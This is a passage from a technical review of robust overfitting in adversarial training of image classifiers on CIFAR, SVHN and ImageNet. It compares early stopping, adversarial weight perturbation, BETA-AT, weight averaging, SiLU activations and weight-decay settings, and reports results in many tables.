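| Dataset | Ball | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l_∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | l_2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | l_∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
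| CIFAR-10 | l_2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l_∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | l_2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | l_∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
| ImageNet | l_2 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows need some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training two networks that another group had released, rather than training from scratch. Something besides a loss of robustness was going wrong, since clean accuracy also fell by 13.5 and 23.1 points and the final l_∞ figure varied by almost nine points from epoch to epoch. The paper gives three different values for the l_2 radius.

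Robust overfitting can occur without a sudden drop in the learning rate. On SVHN, where training started at a lower learning rate of 0.01, robust accuracy peaked before the rate was first reduced. On CIFAR-10, lowering the rate gradually gave smoother curves with the same decline, but robust accuracy peaked lower than with a sudden drop. The only schedule change that helped was a slightly lower rate after the drop, which raised the peak robust accuracy of a PreAct ResNet-18 from 53.3% to 54.0%.

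Enlarging the network doesn't prevent the fall either, although it raises accuracy. Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of depth 28 at many widths. Increasing the width multiplier from 10 to 20 raised the best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and the final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%. Larger networks and longer training had opposite effects on robust test accuracy, even though both make it easier to fit the training set.

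Robust overfitting also differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on one-step FGSM examples suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to PGD. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected by running a PGD attack on the training images. A network with robust overfitting still withstands that attack, so the problem can be detected only on images outside the training set.

### Standard training with early stopping

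Robust overfitting matters for every comparison with Mądry's network, because choosing when to stop training can improve robust accuracy more than a new loss does. The published TRADES code trains for 76 epochs and first lowers the learning rate at epoch 75, so it stops very close to peak robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of the longer schedule, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%, about as low as that of standard adversarial training.

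They then applied early stopping to standard adversarial training too. Their best WRN-28-10 checkpoint reached 57.7% under the PGD-20 attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. Under their own slightly stronger PGD attack, the figures were 56.8% and 55.0%. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all recent improvements to adversarial training.

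Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 53.42% for the network that Rice and colleagues released and 53.08% for TRADES, but the first is a WRN-34-20 and the second a WRN-34-10. In the width experiment above, the same doubling of width added 1.4 points, four times the difference between these two entries. When both methods use early stopping at equal width, TRADES leads by 53.08% to 51.77%, according to *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023). The claim is therefore slightly too strong, but its main point holds, because most of the nine-point gap between Mądry's released network and TRADES had little to do with the loss.

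### Choosing the checkpoint on separate images

Early stopping requires knowing when robustness has peaked. Robust accuracy on the training images can't show this because it keeps rising. Many papers instead used the test set to choose the checkpoint, measuring every checkpoint on it and reporting the highest value.

The highest measured accuracy among 200 checkpoints is biased upwards. Each checkpoint's measured accuracy is its true accuracy plus some luck in which images the test set contains. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 53%, this luck is typically about half a point, and the highest of the 200 measurements is likely to be a lucky one. The bias is smaller than it would be for 200 independent measurements, because all checkpoints are tested on the same images and share most of their luck. Still, a test set used to choose the network is no longer an independent check on it.

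Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and chose the PreAct ResNet-18 checkpoint that did best on them. Its robust accuracy on the test set was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. The 0.2-point difference is small, but not negligible in a field where papers report gains of 0.3 points, and the bias from selecting on the test set can be larger for methods whose robust accuracy fluctuates between epochs.

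### Other remedies for overfitting

If the problem is overfitting, the usual remedies should help. Rice and colleagues tried five of them on a PreAct ResNet-18, each at its best setting:

| Remedy | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| l_1 penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| l_2 penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
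| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 pseudo-labelled images | 59.8% | 52.9% |

The paper gives two different final values for the l_2 penalty. With no remedy, the same network fell from 52.8% to 44.4% in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, and Cutout both prevented much of the decline, but neither raised the peak by more than 0.4 points. Stronger penalties on the weights stopped the overfitting, but only by keeping the network from fitting the training images well.

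Carmon's gain from Cutout came from runs that had continued past their best checkpoint. When both networks stop at their best checkpoint, Cutout gives no gain here.

Only the extra images from Carmon's robust self-training clearly beat early stopping. With these images, robust accuracy kept fluctuating over a range of almost ten points even after the training error had settled. The low final accuracy comes from this instability rather than a steady decline, so early stopping is still useful with extra data to avoid ending on a bad epoch.

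### Perturbing the weights

Early stopping skips the second half of the training run. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a PreAct ResNet-18 withstood the attack on about 60% of its training images around epoch 100. By epoch 200, it withstood the attack on 84% of training images but only 43% of test images. They wanted the network to keep fitting the training images without losing robustness on other images.

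Their method adds a second attack, this time on the weights. Before each update, it moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the adversarial loss, and then trains the network to do well even from there. With v for the change to the weights θ, the objective is

```
min over θ of  max over v of  E [ max over δ in S of  L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

with  ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ · ‖θ_l‖  for every layer l
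```

The two maximisations are not interchangeable because each image has its own perturbation δ, while all images share a single weight perturbation v, which must raise their average loss.

The limit on v is relative to the size of each layer's weights because absolute sizes mean little in these networks. With the common ReLU activation, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the two layers have norms of 20 and 5. A fixed limit of 0.1 would allow changes of 0.5% and 2%. After the rescaling, the norms are 200 and 0.5, and the same limit would allow changes of 0.05% and 20%. With γ = 0.005, each layer can change by up to 0.5% both before and after the rescaling.

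One update of AWP with standard adversarial training works as follows:

1. Run ten steps of PGD on the images in the batch, as usual.
2. Compute the gradient g of the average loss on the altered images with respect to the weights. In each layer, set v_l = γ · ‖θ_l‖ · g_l / ‖g_l‖, a single step of the maximum length.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss again on the same altered images, now with weights θ + v.
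4. Remove v and apply this second gradient to the original weights: θ ← θ − η · ∇L(θ + v), where η is the learning rate.

Weight perturbation can be combined with TRADES or MART by changing only the loss. Finding the perturbation v adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven that ten-step adversarial training already needs, and Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. Using five or ten steps instead of one to find v made almost no difference.

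### The flatness argument

AWP favours weights around which the loss is flat. For example, a network with a single weight might have two possible solutions. At the first, the training loss is 0.10 and rises on both sides by 50 times the squared distance. At the second, the loss is 0.30 and rises by only twice the squared distance. The first is better under ordinary training because its loss is lower. If an attacker can move the weight by 0.1, however, the losses become 0.60 and 0.32, so the second is better under AWP.

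The usual reason to expect flat solutions to do better on new images is that the test loss, as a function of the weights, is similar but not identical to the training loss. If the test loss were the training loss curve shifted sideways by 0.1, the two solutions would have test losses of 0.60 and 0.32.

Wu and colleagues looked for this pattern by moving a network's weights in a random direction and plotting the adversarial loss, generating new adversarial examples for every point. Two earlier groups had found no clear pattern, but they had reused examples made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss. Wu and colleagues found that the curve stayed flat up to the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, then grew steadily sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. They saw the same pattern with other datasets, networks and learning-rate schedules, and for l_2 balls.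 TRADES, MART and robust self-training gave flatter curves than standard training run to the end.

A flat curve does not by itself ensure high test robustness. The early-stopped network had the flattest curve and the smallest gap between training and test robustness of the methods compared, but not the highest test robustness, because it hadn't fitted its training images well enough. Similarly, AWP with γ = 0.02 gave the flattest curve of the settings tried but lowered robustness on both training and test images. Values of γ between 0.001 and 0.005 worked best.

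The paper also offers a theoretical justification for AWP based on a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected test error of a network with random noise in its weights. The bound is the sum of the training error, the increase in training error that the noise causes, and a term that depends on the amounts of noise and training data. AWP reduces the worst-case version of the second term. But for a network with ten million weights and noise as small as AWP's perturbations, the third term is in the thousands, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for networks of this size, and the case for AWP depends on its experimental results.

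A comparison with random weight perturbations suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters. Random perturbations flattened the curve only when they were at least 0.6 times as large as the weights themselves, more than a hundred times AWP's usual size. Perturbations that large made the network hard to train, and test robustness fell.

### What AWP adds

On a PreAct ResNet-18, AWP raised the best checkpoint and removed most of the decline on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are averages over five runs, under PGD-20, with the same radii as above:

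| Dataset and norm | Standard: best | Standard: last | AWP: best | AWP: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞ | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2 | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞ | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| CIFAR-100, l_2 | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% |
| SVHN, l_∞ | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| SVHN, l_2 | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |

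SVHN is a partial exception, since with l_2 perturbations the fall from the best checkpoint to the last is larger with AWP (4.8 points) than without it (1.8), though AWP still ends higher. On CIFAR-10 with l_∞ perturbations, the best checkpoint's clean accuracy also fell from 85.57% to 82.00%.

The larger networks lost much less. Wu and colleagues added AWP to five methods on CIFAR-10, using a WRN-34-10 for the first three and a WRN-28-10 for the two with extra data. Each cell gives the value without and then with AWP:

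| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.07% → 85.57% | 56.10% → 58.14% | 52.60% → 54.04% | 1.44 |
| TRADES | 84.65% → 85.36% | 56.33% → 59.27% | 53.08% → 56.17% | 3.09 |
| MART | 84.17% → 84.43% | 58.56% → 60.68% | 51.10% → 54.23% | 3.13 |
| Adversarial pre-training | 87.89% → 88.33% | 57.37% → 61.40% | 54.92% → 57.39% | 2.47 |
| Robust self-training | 89.69% → 88.25% | 62.60% → 63.73% | 59.53% → 60.05% | 0.52 |

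The gains from weight perturbation mostly survive AutoAttack, unlike those of MART and GAIRAT. RobustBench lists the TRADES version at 56.17%, the highest figure without additional data when it appeared, and the version with robust self-training at 60.04%. The TRADES version also exceeds adversarial pre-training, which reaches 54.92% even with ImageNet as additional training data.

The size of the gains is less certain. Some of the baselines are networks released by other groups. The 53.08%, for example, is the AutoAttack result of Zhang's original TRADES network, which had a shorter training schedule and a slightly smaller radius, so part of the three-point gain could come from other differences in training. Wu and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint separately for each attack and describe no validation set, which matters most for the half-point gain on robust self-training. A later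 comparison supports a gain of about two points. In *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory*, a PreAct ResNet-18 with early stopping has 47.43% robust accuracy under AutoAttack without AWP and 49.65% with it, while averaging the weights over training gives 48.61%.

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes AWP's gain mainly to suppressing robust overfitting. Small weight perturbations raised the best robust accuracy somewhat, but large ones lowered it considerably, apparently because the network had to use capacity to withstand them. The overfitting explanation fits AWP's small gain on robust self-training, where the extra images had already prevented most of the overfitting.

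### Different objectives for attacker and defender

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to the attack used in training. In Mądry's formulation, the attacker maximises the same cross-entropy loss that the defender minimises. This loss is an upper bound on the classification error (up to a constant factor), so making it small makes errors rare, but raising it need not cause any. PGD can raise the loss by spreading probability over many wrong classes without lifting any of them above the correct one, a weakness that made MART and GAIRAT look robust.

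Robey and colleagues therefore give the two sides separate objectives, which makes the game non-zero-sum. With z_j for the logit of class j,

```
defender:  min over θ of  E [ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]
attacker:  δ* maximises  z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)  over all δ in S and all wrong classes j
```

If the attacker's maximum is positive, δ* is an adversarial example. Otherwise, no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction to a wrong class. This equivalence is exact, but it assumes the attacker can find the maximum, and gradient ascent on a deep network can get stuck.

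The BETA attack runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. On nine leading RobustBench networks, 30 steps of BETA left accuracies within 0.2 points of those under AutoAttack. The training method, BETA-AT, uses this attack and then updates the weights with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. CIFAR-10 requires nine searches per image, so with ten steps per search, a weight update takes 91 forward and backward passes instead of 11. The number of passes BETA-AT needs grows with the number of classes.

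Results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best checkpoint chosen on a validation set:

| Training method | PGD-40: best | PGD-40: last | Auto-PGD: best | Auto-PGD: last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

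BETA-AT hardly declines after its peak, so its last checkpoint beats the other methods' last checkpoints. At the best checkpoint, the ten-step version is no better than standard training, and the twenty-step version is less than a point ahead under Auto-PGD. Robey and colleagues give no full AutoAttack result for BETA-AT, and they tested it on one dataset with one small network.

The baselines also look weak. Rice's early-stopped PreAct ResNet-18, a network of about the same size, reached 53.1% under ten-step PGD, compared with 49.96% for the twenty-step BETA-AT network. The last checkpoint of standard training also scores three points higher under Auto-PGD than under PGD-40, though Auto-PGD should be the stronger attack. BETA-AT may well reduce overfitting, but these experiments don't show that it beats properly tuned standard training with early stopping.

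Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the attacker's objective. But if a poor attack were the whole cause, the network should also fail on its training images under a better attack. Rice and colleagues found that robustness declined only on images outside the training set, under the same kind of attack as in training. A stronger attack could still help by making the training images harder to fit.

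### Why robustness falls

There are several competing explanations for robust overfitting. Yang et al. (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, summarise the usual explanation, which is that late in training, networks rely more on patterns such as fine textures, which predict the labels but are easy to disturb, and the loss becomes sharper. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) instead attributes it to training objectives that do not account for the statistical error of a finite sample.

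*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) gives the most specific recent account of this overfitting. It distinguishes features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network tell a car from a cat or a ship, but they also raise the logit for "truck". Early in training, when the loss is high, learning about wheels lowers it. Later, the remaining loss comes partly from the probability that wheels give to "truck", since the label for a car image is 100% "car". The network can reduce this loss by relying less on wheels and more on, say, the shape of a car's roof, but an attacker then needs to disturb fewer features to fool it.

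To test this, they broke down each class's logit into the contributions of individual features in the network's last layer, averaged these over attacked test images of the class, and measured how similar the averages were between classes. A higher total similarity means more use of shared features. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 at three l_∞ radii, the totals were:

| Training radius | Epoch 10 | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Fall in robust accuracy, best to last |
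|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 5.3 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

The network's use of shared features rises and falls with its robustness. At the larger radii, it learns fewer shared features and also loses less robustness. At a radius of 2/255, there was little overfitting and the features changed little. The pattern also appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, for l_2 balls, and in a vision transformer.

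The account also explains why soft labels help. In knowledge distillation, a trained teacher network might label the image as 90% car and 8% truck, so the loss no longer penalises all use of wheels. In the experiments with distillation, robustness and the use of shared features were nearly the same at the best and last checkpoints.

Wei and colleagues add a theorem for a linear classifier with three classes. Above a certain attack radius, minimising the adversarial loss sets the weight on shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would make the classifier more robust. The theorem assumes access to the whole data distribution, so overfitting in the usual sense can't occur. It therefore shows that minimising the loss can discard useful features, but doesn't show that this happens late in training. The measurements are correlations, and distillation changes more than the use of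 shared features.

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts more weight on memorisation. It tracks test images on which a network resists attack when its robustness peaks but not at the end of training. The network still classifies the unaltered images correctly, so it has retained what it learned about the classes. But it has also fitted noise specific to its training images, and an attacker can exploit its sensitivity to that noise to override the correct answer. This agrees with Rice's CIFAR-10 run, in which clean accuracy rose by half a point while robust accuracy fell by eight points.

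Memorisation and the loss of shared features can occur together, and Wei and colleagues' account includes both. Memorisation more easily explains why adding half a million images nearly stops the decline, since noise in individual images is harder to memorise when there are more images. The loss of shared features better explains why changing only the labels can have a similar effect.

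## A controlled study of which ingredients help

Many of the comparisons so far are between networks trained by different groups, so part of the gain attributed to a new loss may come from a better learning-rate schedule or a luckier run. In 2020, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind removed much of this uncertainty by training more than 150 networks with the same code and changing one ingredient at a time. Most single changes added about a percentage point of robust accuracy or less. Combining the useful ones in a larger network raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 53.74% to 57.20% without extra data, and from 59.53% to 65.88% with it.

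### The baseline and its noise

The baseline is a WRN-28-10 trained with standard adversarial training, using ten attack steps. Gowal and colleagues tested most changes both on CIFAR-10 alone and with Carmon's 500,000 pseudo-labelled images added.

For each change, they trained two networks. They kept each network's weights that did best under PGD-40 on 1,024 validation images, then used the same images to pick the better network. They used the test set only after this selection. The final evaluation combined two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks with MultiTargeted, all with several restarts. On two public networks, this combination gave robust accuracies within 0.06 points of AutoAttack's. The robust accuracies below come from it unless another attack is named.

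They also trained the baseline ten times to measure chance variation. Robust accuracy was 50.80±0.23% without extra data and 58.41±0.25% with it. If the ± is a standard deviation, as is usual, chance is an unlikely explanation only for differences of about half a point or more. Even then, about one in twenty modifications with no real effect would pass that threshold, and the study tried dozens. A gain that appears in both data settings is therefore better evidence than a large gain in one. Clean accuracy without extra data varied by ±1.20 points, so small differences in it mean little.

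The table shows how far each change moved robust accuracy from the baseline, in points:

| Change | CIFAR-10 only | With extra data |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES loss | +1.11 | +1.04 |
| MART loss | +1.13 | −0.16 |
| Training radius of 9.6/255 | +1.01 | +0.36 |
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | +0.51 | +0.46 |
| WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-28-10 | +2.11 | +2.49 |
| Weight averaging | +1.41 | +0.73 |
| SiLU activation | +0.60 | +1.13 |
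| Label smoothing of 0.2 | +0.45 | +0.48 |
| Batch size of 512 instead of 128 | +0.88 | not applicable |
| 3:7 ratio of labelled to unlabelled images | not applicable | +0.95 |
| New selection of 500,000 images | not applicable | +0.71 |

### The loss and the training attack

Standard training reached 50.80% without extra data and 58.41% with it, TRADES reached 51.91% and 59.45%, and MART reached 51.93% and 58.25%. All three used early stopping, and TRADES still led standard training by about one point in both settings. MART's gain disappears with extra data, and its tendency to mask gradients is another reason for caution.

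Standard training can get much of the benefit of TRADES by attacking within a larger ball than the one used for testing. Without extra data, standard training with a radius of 9.6/255 reached 51.81% robust and 83.60% clean accuracy, nearly matching TRADES in robust accuracy (51.91%) and exceeding it in clean accuracy (82.74%). With extra data, the larger radius added only 0.36 points, which is close to the noise, and TRADES kept a lead of 0.7 points. Increasing the radius for TRADES gave inconsistent results, since 8.8/255 added 0.89 points without extra data but lost 0.24 points with it.

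The attack can also maximise a different loss from the one used to update the weights. Gowal and colleagues tried the margin loss, the gap between the highest wrong logit and the correct one, which the C&W attack also maximises. In standard training with extra data, it gave 61.53% robust accuracy under a PGD-40 attack on the same loss but 55.18% under the stronger combination of attacks, three points below the baseline. The large difference between the two results suggests gradient masking. This makes the lack of a full AutoAttack result for Robey's BETA-AT more important, because BETA-AT also trains against margin attacks, although it searches each wrong class separately.

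Replacing the KL divergence with the cross-entropy loss in the attack inside TRADES raised robust accuracy to 52.76% without extra data but lowered it to 58.98% with extra data. The increase is larger than the noise and the decrease is about as large as the noise, so neither loss is clearly better.

More attack steps helped throughout. Without extra data, robust accuracy was 33.48% with one step, 47.91% with four, 50.05% with eight and 51.31% with sixteen. Using sixteen steps instead of the baseline ten requires about 50% more computation and adds only half a point, but the same gain appeared with extra data, so it is probably real.

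### Extra images and larger networks

Gowal and colleagues selected new sets of images from 80 Million Tiny Images, using a different classifier from Carmon's. Each set contained the images to which the classifier gave the highest scores, with equal numbers for each class. Standard training then gave these results:

| Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon's 500,000 | 90.93% | 58.41% |
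| New 200,000 | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| New 500,000 | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| New 1 million | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images clearly helped. Adding another 500,000 seems to have had no effect. Gowal and colleagues describe this second step as harmful, but the drop of 0.23 points is no larger than one standard deviation between identical runs. The last 500,000 images had lower scores, so fewer of them probably showed any of the ten classes.

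The new set's lead of 0.71 points over Carmon's is harder to interpret. The group removed duplicates of test images but did not report how similar an image had to be to count as a duplicate. Any near-copies left in the training data could account for a gain of this size.

The ratio of labelled to unlabelled images in each batch mattered about as much. With Carmon's equal split, the network trains on each CIFAR-10 image ten times as often as on each unlabelled one. A 3:7 ratio reduced this to about four times as often and raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points to 59.36%. Ratios of 4:6 and 2:8 gave 59.04% and 59.13%, so the exact value in this range hardly matters. With a million unlabelled images, the 3:7 ratio added 1.32 points.

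Increasing network size gave the largest single gains. Robust accuracy rose from 50.80% for the WRN-28-10 to 53.24% for a WRN-46-20, and from 58.41% to 61.14% with extra data. Depth seems to be a better use of computation than width. A WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as a WRN-28-20, roughly five hours on DeepMind's hardware, but was 0.96 points more robust without extra data and 0.66 points more robust with it. Larger networks were not always more robust, though. A WRN-34-15 scored 51.12%, below both the shallower WRN-28-15 (51.79%) and the narrower WRN-34-10 (51.18%).

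A much larger study supports the preference for depth. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 1,200 networks and found that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones at equal computation. They also found that the standard Wide ResNet design, which has the same number of layers in each of its three stages, is inefficient. A network redistributed to have fewer layers and channels in the last stage was more robust than a WRN-70-16 and had one fourteenth as many parameters.

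### How weight averaging works

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the weights during training. After every update, the program computes

```
θ_avg  ←  τ · θ_avg  +  (1 − τ) · θ
```

where θ are the current weights and τ is slightly below 1. With τ = 0.995, the weights from 200 updates ago count about 37% as much as the latest ones, and those from 1,000 updates ago less than 1%. Training continues from θ as if the average did not exist, and θ_avg replaces θ only for testing. The method needs memory for one more set of weights and almost no extra computation.

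*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces weight averaging to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990. *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization* (2018) popularized it for ordinary deep learning. In 2020, Gowal et al. and Chen et al. independently found that it also helps adversarial training.

Averaging the weights helps partly by removing noise. Suppose a one-weight network has loss θ², and the updates keep overshooting, so θ jumps between 0.3 and −0.3. The loss is 0.09 after every update, but the average weight is near 0, where the loss is also near 0. Lowering the learning rate would have a similar effect by making the jumps smaller.

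Weight averaging also approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) compared three snapshots from one training run. Their robust accuracies were nearly equal, but each snapshot failed on an average of 888 images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that both of the others got right. Combining the snapshots can correct many of those errors. If the network's output changes almost linearly with small changes in the weights, averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the predictions, but requires running only one network.

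In Gowal's experiments, averaging raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra data and by 0.73 points with it. The gain without extra data is well supported, because all six values of τ from 0.9875 to 0.999 beat the baseline by more than half a point. With extra data, only τ = 0.995 beat it by that much, and τ = 0.999 lowered robust accuracy by 1.25 points. The 0.73-point figure is the best of nine results, so it probably overstates the gain.

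Averaging the weights also makes it less important to stop training at exactly the right time. With ordinary weights, a checkpoint taken a few epochs after the peak is noticeably worse. The averaged network changes slowly because each new set of weights has little influence on it, and it stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs.

However, it does not prevent robust overfitting. As training continues, overfitted weights gradually replace the good ones in the average. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that whether averaging limits the decline in robustness can depend strongly on τ and the epoch at which averaging starts.

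Rebuffi's group therefore combined averaging with CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another. CutMix stops the late decline but doesn't raise the peak without averaging. With averaging, it raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 57.50%, and a WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% without extra data. Adding one ingredient at a time to a fixed baseline would have missed this gain. In Gowal's tests, which didn't use averaging, more elaborate augmentation had mostly lowered robust accuracy.

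### Smooth activation functions

An activation function is applied to each number that passes between a network's layers. The usual choice, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smooth alternative:

```
SiLU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−x))
```

SiLU turns 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) had argued that smooth functions give both the attack and the weight updates better gradients. On ImageNet, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33% to 42.3%, and every smooth function tested added at least 5.7 points.

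On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found much smaller effects. They put SiLU's gain at 0.8 points without extra data, although their detailed results give 51.40%, a gain of only 0.6. With extra data, the gain was 1.13 points. Smoothness alone can't be the reason, because softplus, which is also smooth, was 0.2 points below ReLU without extra data and 0.6 below with it. GELU was no better than ReLU without extra data but almost as good as SiLU with it.

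Whether SiLU helps seems to depend on the rest of the training recipe. Huang and colleagues found that ReLU was usually at least as good as smooth functions in a basic 100-epoch recipe, but that SiLU was better in a 400-epoch recipe with weight averaging. They also had to exempt the normalisation layers' scaling parameters from weight decay. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that SiLU prevents robust overfitting. If so, early stopping would already provide part of SiLU's benefit.

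### The combined recipe

Gowal and colleagues then combined TRADES, weight averaging, SiLU and a WRN-70-16, and used the 3:7 ratio when they had extra data. They kept the same settings for l_2 balls and for CIFAR-100. These are AutoAttack results, next to the best earlier ones that they list:

| Test | Extra data | Earlier best | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | no | 53.74% | 85.29% | 57.20% |
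| CIFAR-10, l_∞, 8/255 | yes | 59.53% | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 128/255 | no | 69.24% | 90.90% | 74.50% |
| CIFAR-10, l_2, 128/255 | yes | 72.91% | 94.74% | 80.53% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | no | 18.95% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| CIFAR-100, l_∞, 8/255 | yes | 28.42% | 69.15% | 36.88% |

The recipe evidently works beyond the test on which the group developed it, but the gains are not comparable across rows. The earlier l_2 results came from ResNet-50s and the earlier CIFAR-100 results from ResNet-18s, both far smaller than a WRN-70-16. The fairest comparisons are those on CIFAR-10 with l_∞ perturbations in which the old and new results use the same network. In these, the recipe gained 3.12 points without extra data, to 56.86% with a WRN-34-20, and 3.27 points with extra data, to 62.80% with a WRN-28-10. About half of the headline gain of 6.35 points came from the larger network.

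The sum of the separate gains is surprisingly close to the combined gain. For the WRN-28-10 with extra data, the loss, averaging, activation, mixing ratio and new images added a total of 4.56 points when tested one by one, and 4.35 points when used together. This is some evidence that the smaller gains were not all luck, although an overestimate of one gain could have offset an underestimate of another.

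The results have also held up. In RobustBench's April 2026 list, the lowest known robust accuracies of the two WRN-70-16s are still those from the original evaluation, 65.87% and 57.14%. The models rank 13th and 47th.

### Weight decay and the "Bag of Tricks"

At almost the same time, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, studied how much robustness depends on settings that papers rarely discuss. They listed the settings of about twenty published methods and found that the methods differed in learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and weight decay, even when they used the same network.

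Weight decay mattered most. It is the l_2 penalty on the weights that Rice and colleagues had tried against overfitting, and *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) gives its usual form as (λ/2)·‖θ‖², added to the loss. Published methods used three values of λ. The table shows robust accuracy for standard adversarial training, under AutoAttack for Pang's networks and under the combined attack for Gowal's:

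| Network | λ = 0.0001 | λ = 0.0002 | λ = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang, WRN-34-10 | 46.43% | 48.72% | 52.19% |
| Pang, WRN-34-20 | 47.58% | 49.03% | 53.26% |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 50.72% | not tested | 50.80% |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10, extra data | 57.40% | not tested | 58.41% |

Without extra data, both groups got their best results with a weight decay of 0.0005. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 added almost six points of robust accuracy for Pang's group but nothing for Gowal's. The reason for this difference is unclear, because both groups used early stopping, the same initial learning rate and similar networks. Pang's group found that low weight decay brings on overfitting sooner, but cutting the learning rate earlier did not close the gap. Clean accuracy barely changed in their runs, so someone tuning a network on unaltered images would not have noticed the problem.

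The original TRADES code uses a weight decay λ of 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES on a WRN-34-10 at 8/255, raising λ to 0.0005 increased its AutoAttack accuracy from 51.54% to 53.80%. Five runs with the higher value averaged 53.94±0.10%. This setting therefore mattered at least as much as the choice between TRADES and standard adversarial training, which made a difference of 1.0 to 2.2 points in Pang's experiments with otherwise equal settings and 1.1 points in Gowal's.

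The two studies also help to separate real effects from noise in each other's results:

- **Attack strength.** Pang's group tried a method that stops the training attack early on each image. It lowered AutoAttack accuracy by two to three points, which fits Gowal's finding that stronger training attacks work better. Under PGD-10, the loss was usually less than one point.
- **Label smoothing.** This moves a small part of each label's probability to the other classes. At a setting of 0.2, it added 0.7 to 0.8 points for Pang and almost half a point for Gowal. Each gain is small, but all four are positive.
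- **Batch size.** Gowal's gain of 0.88 points from batches of 512 does not recur. Batches of 256 and 1,024 had given no gain in the same study, and Pang's networks did best with 128.
- **Activation functions.** Softplus helped Pang's ResNet-18s but made little difference to the Wide ResNets.

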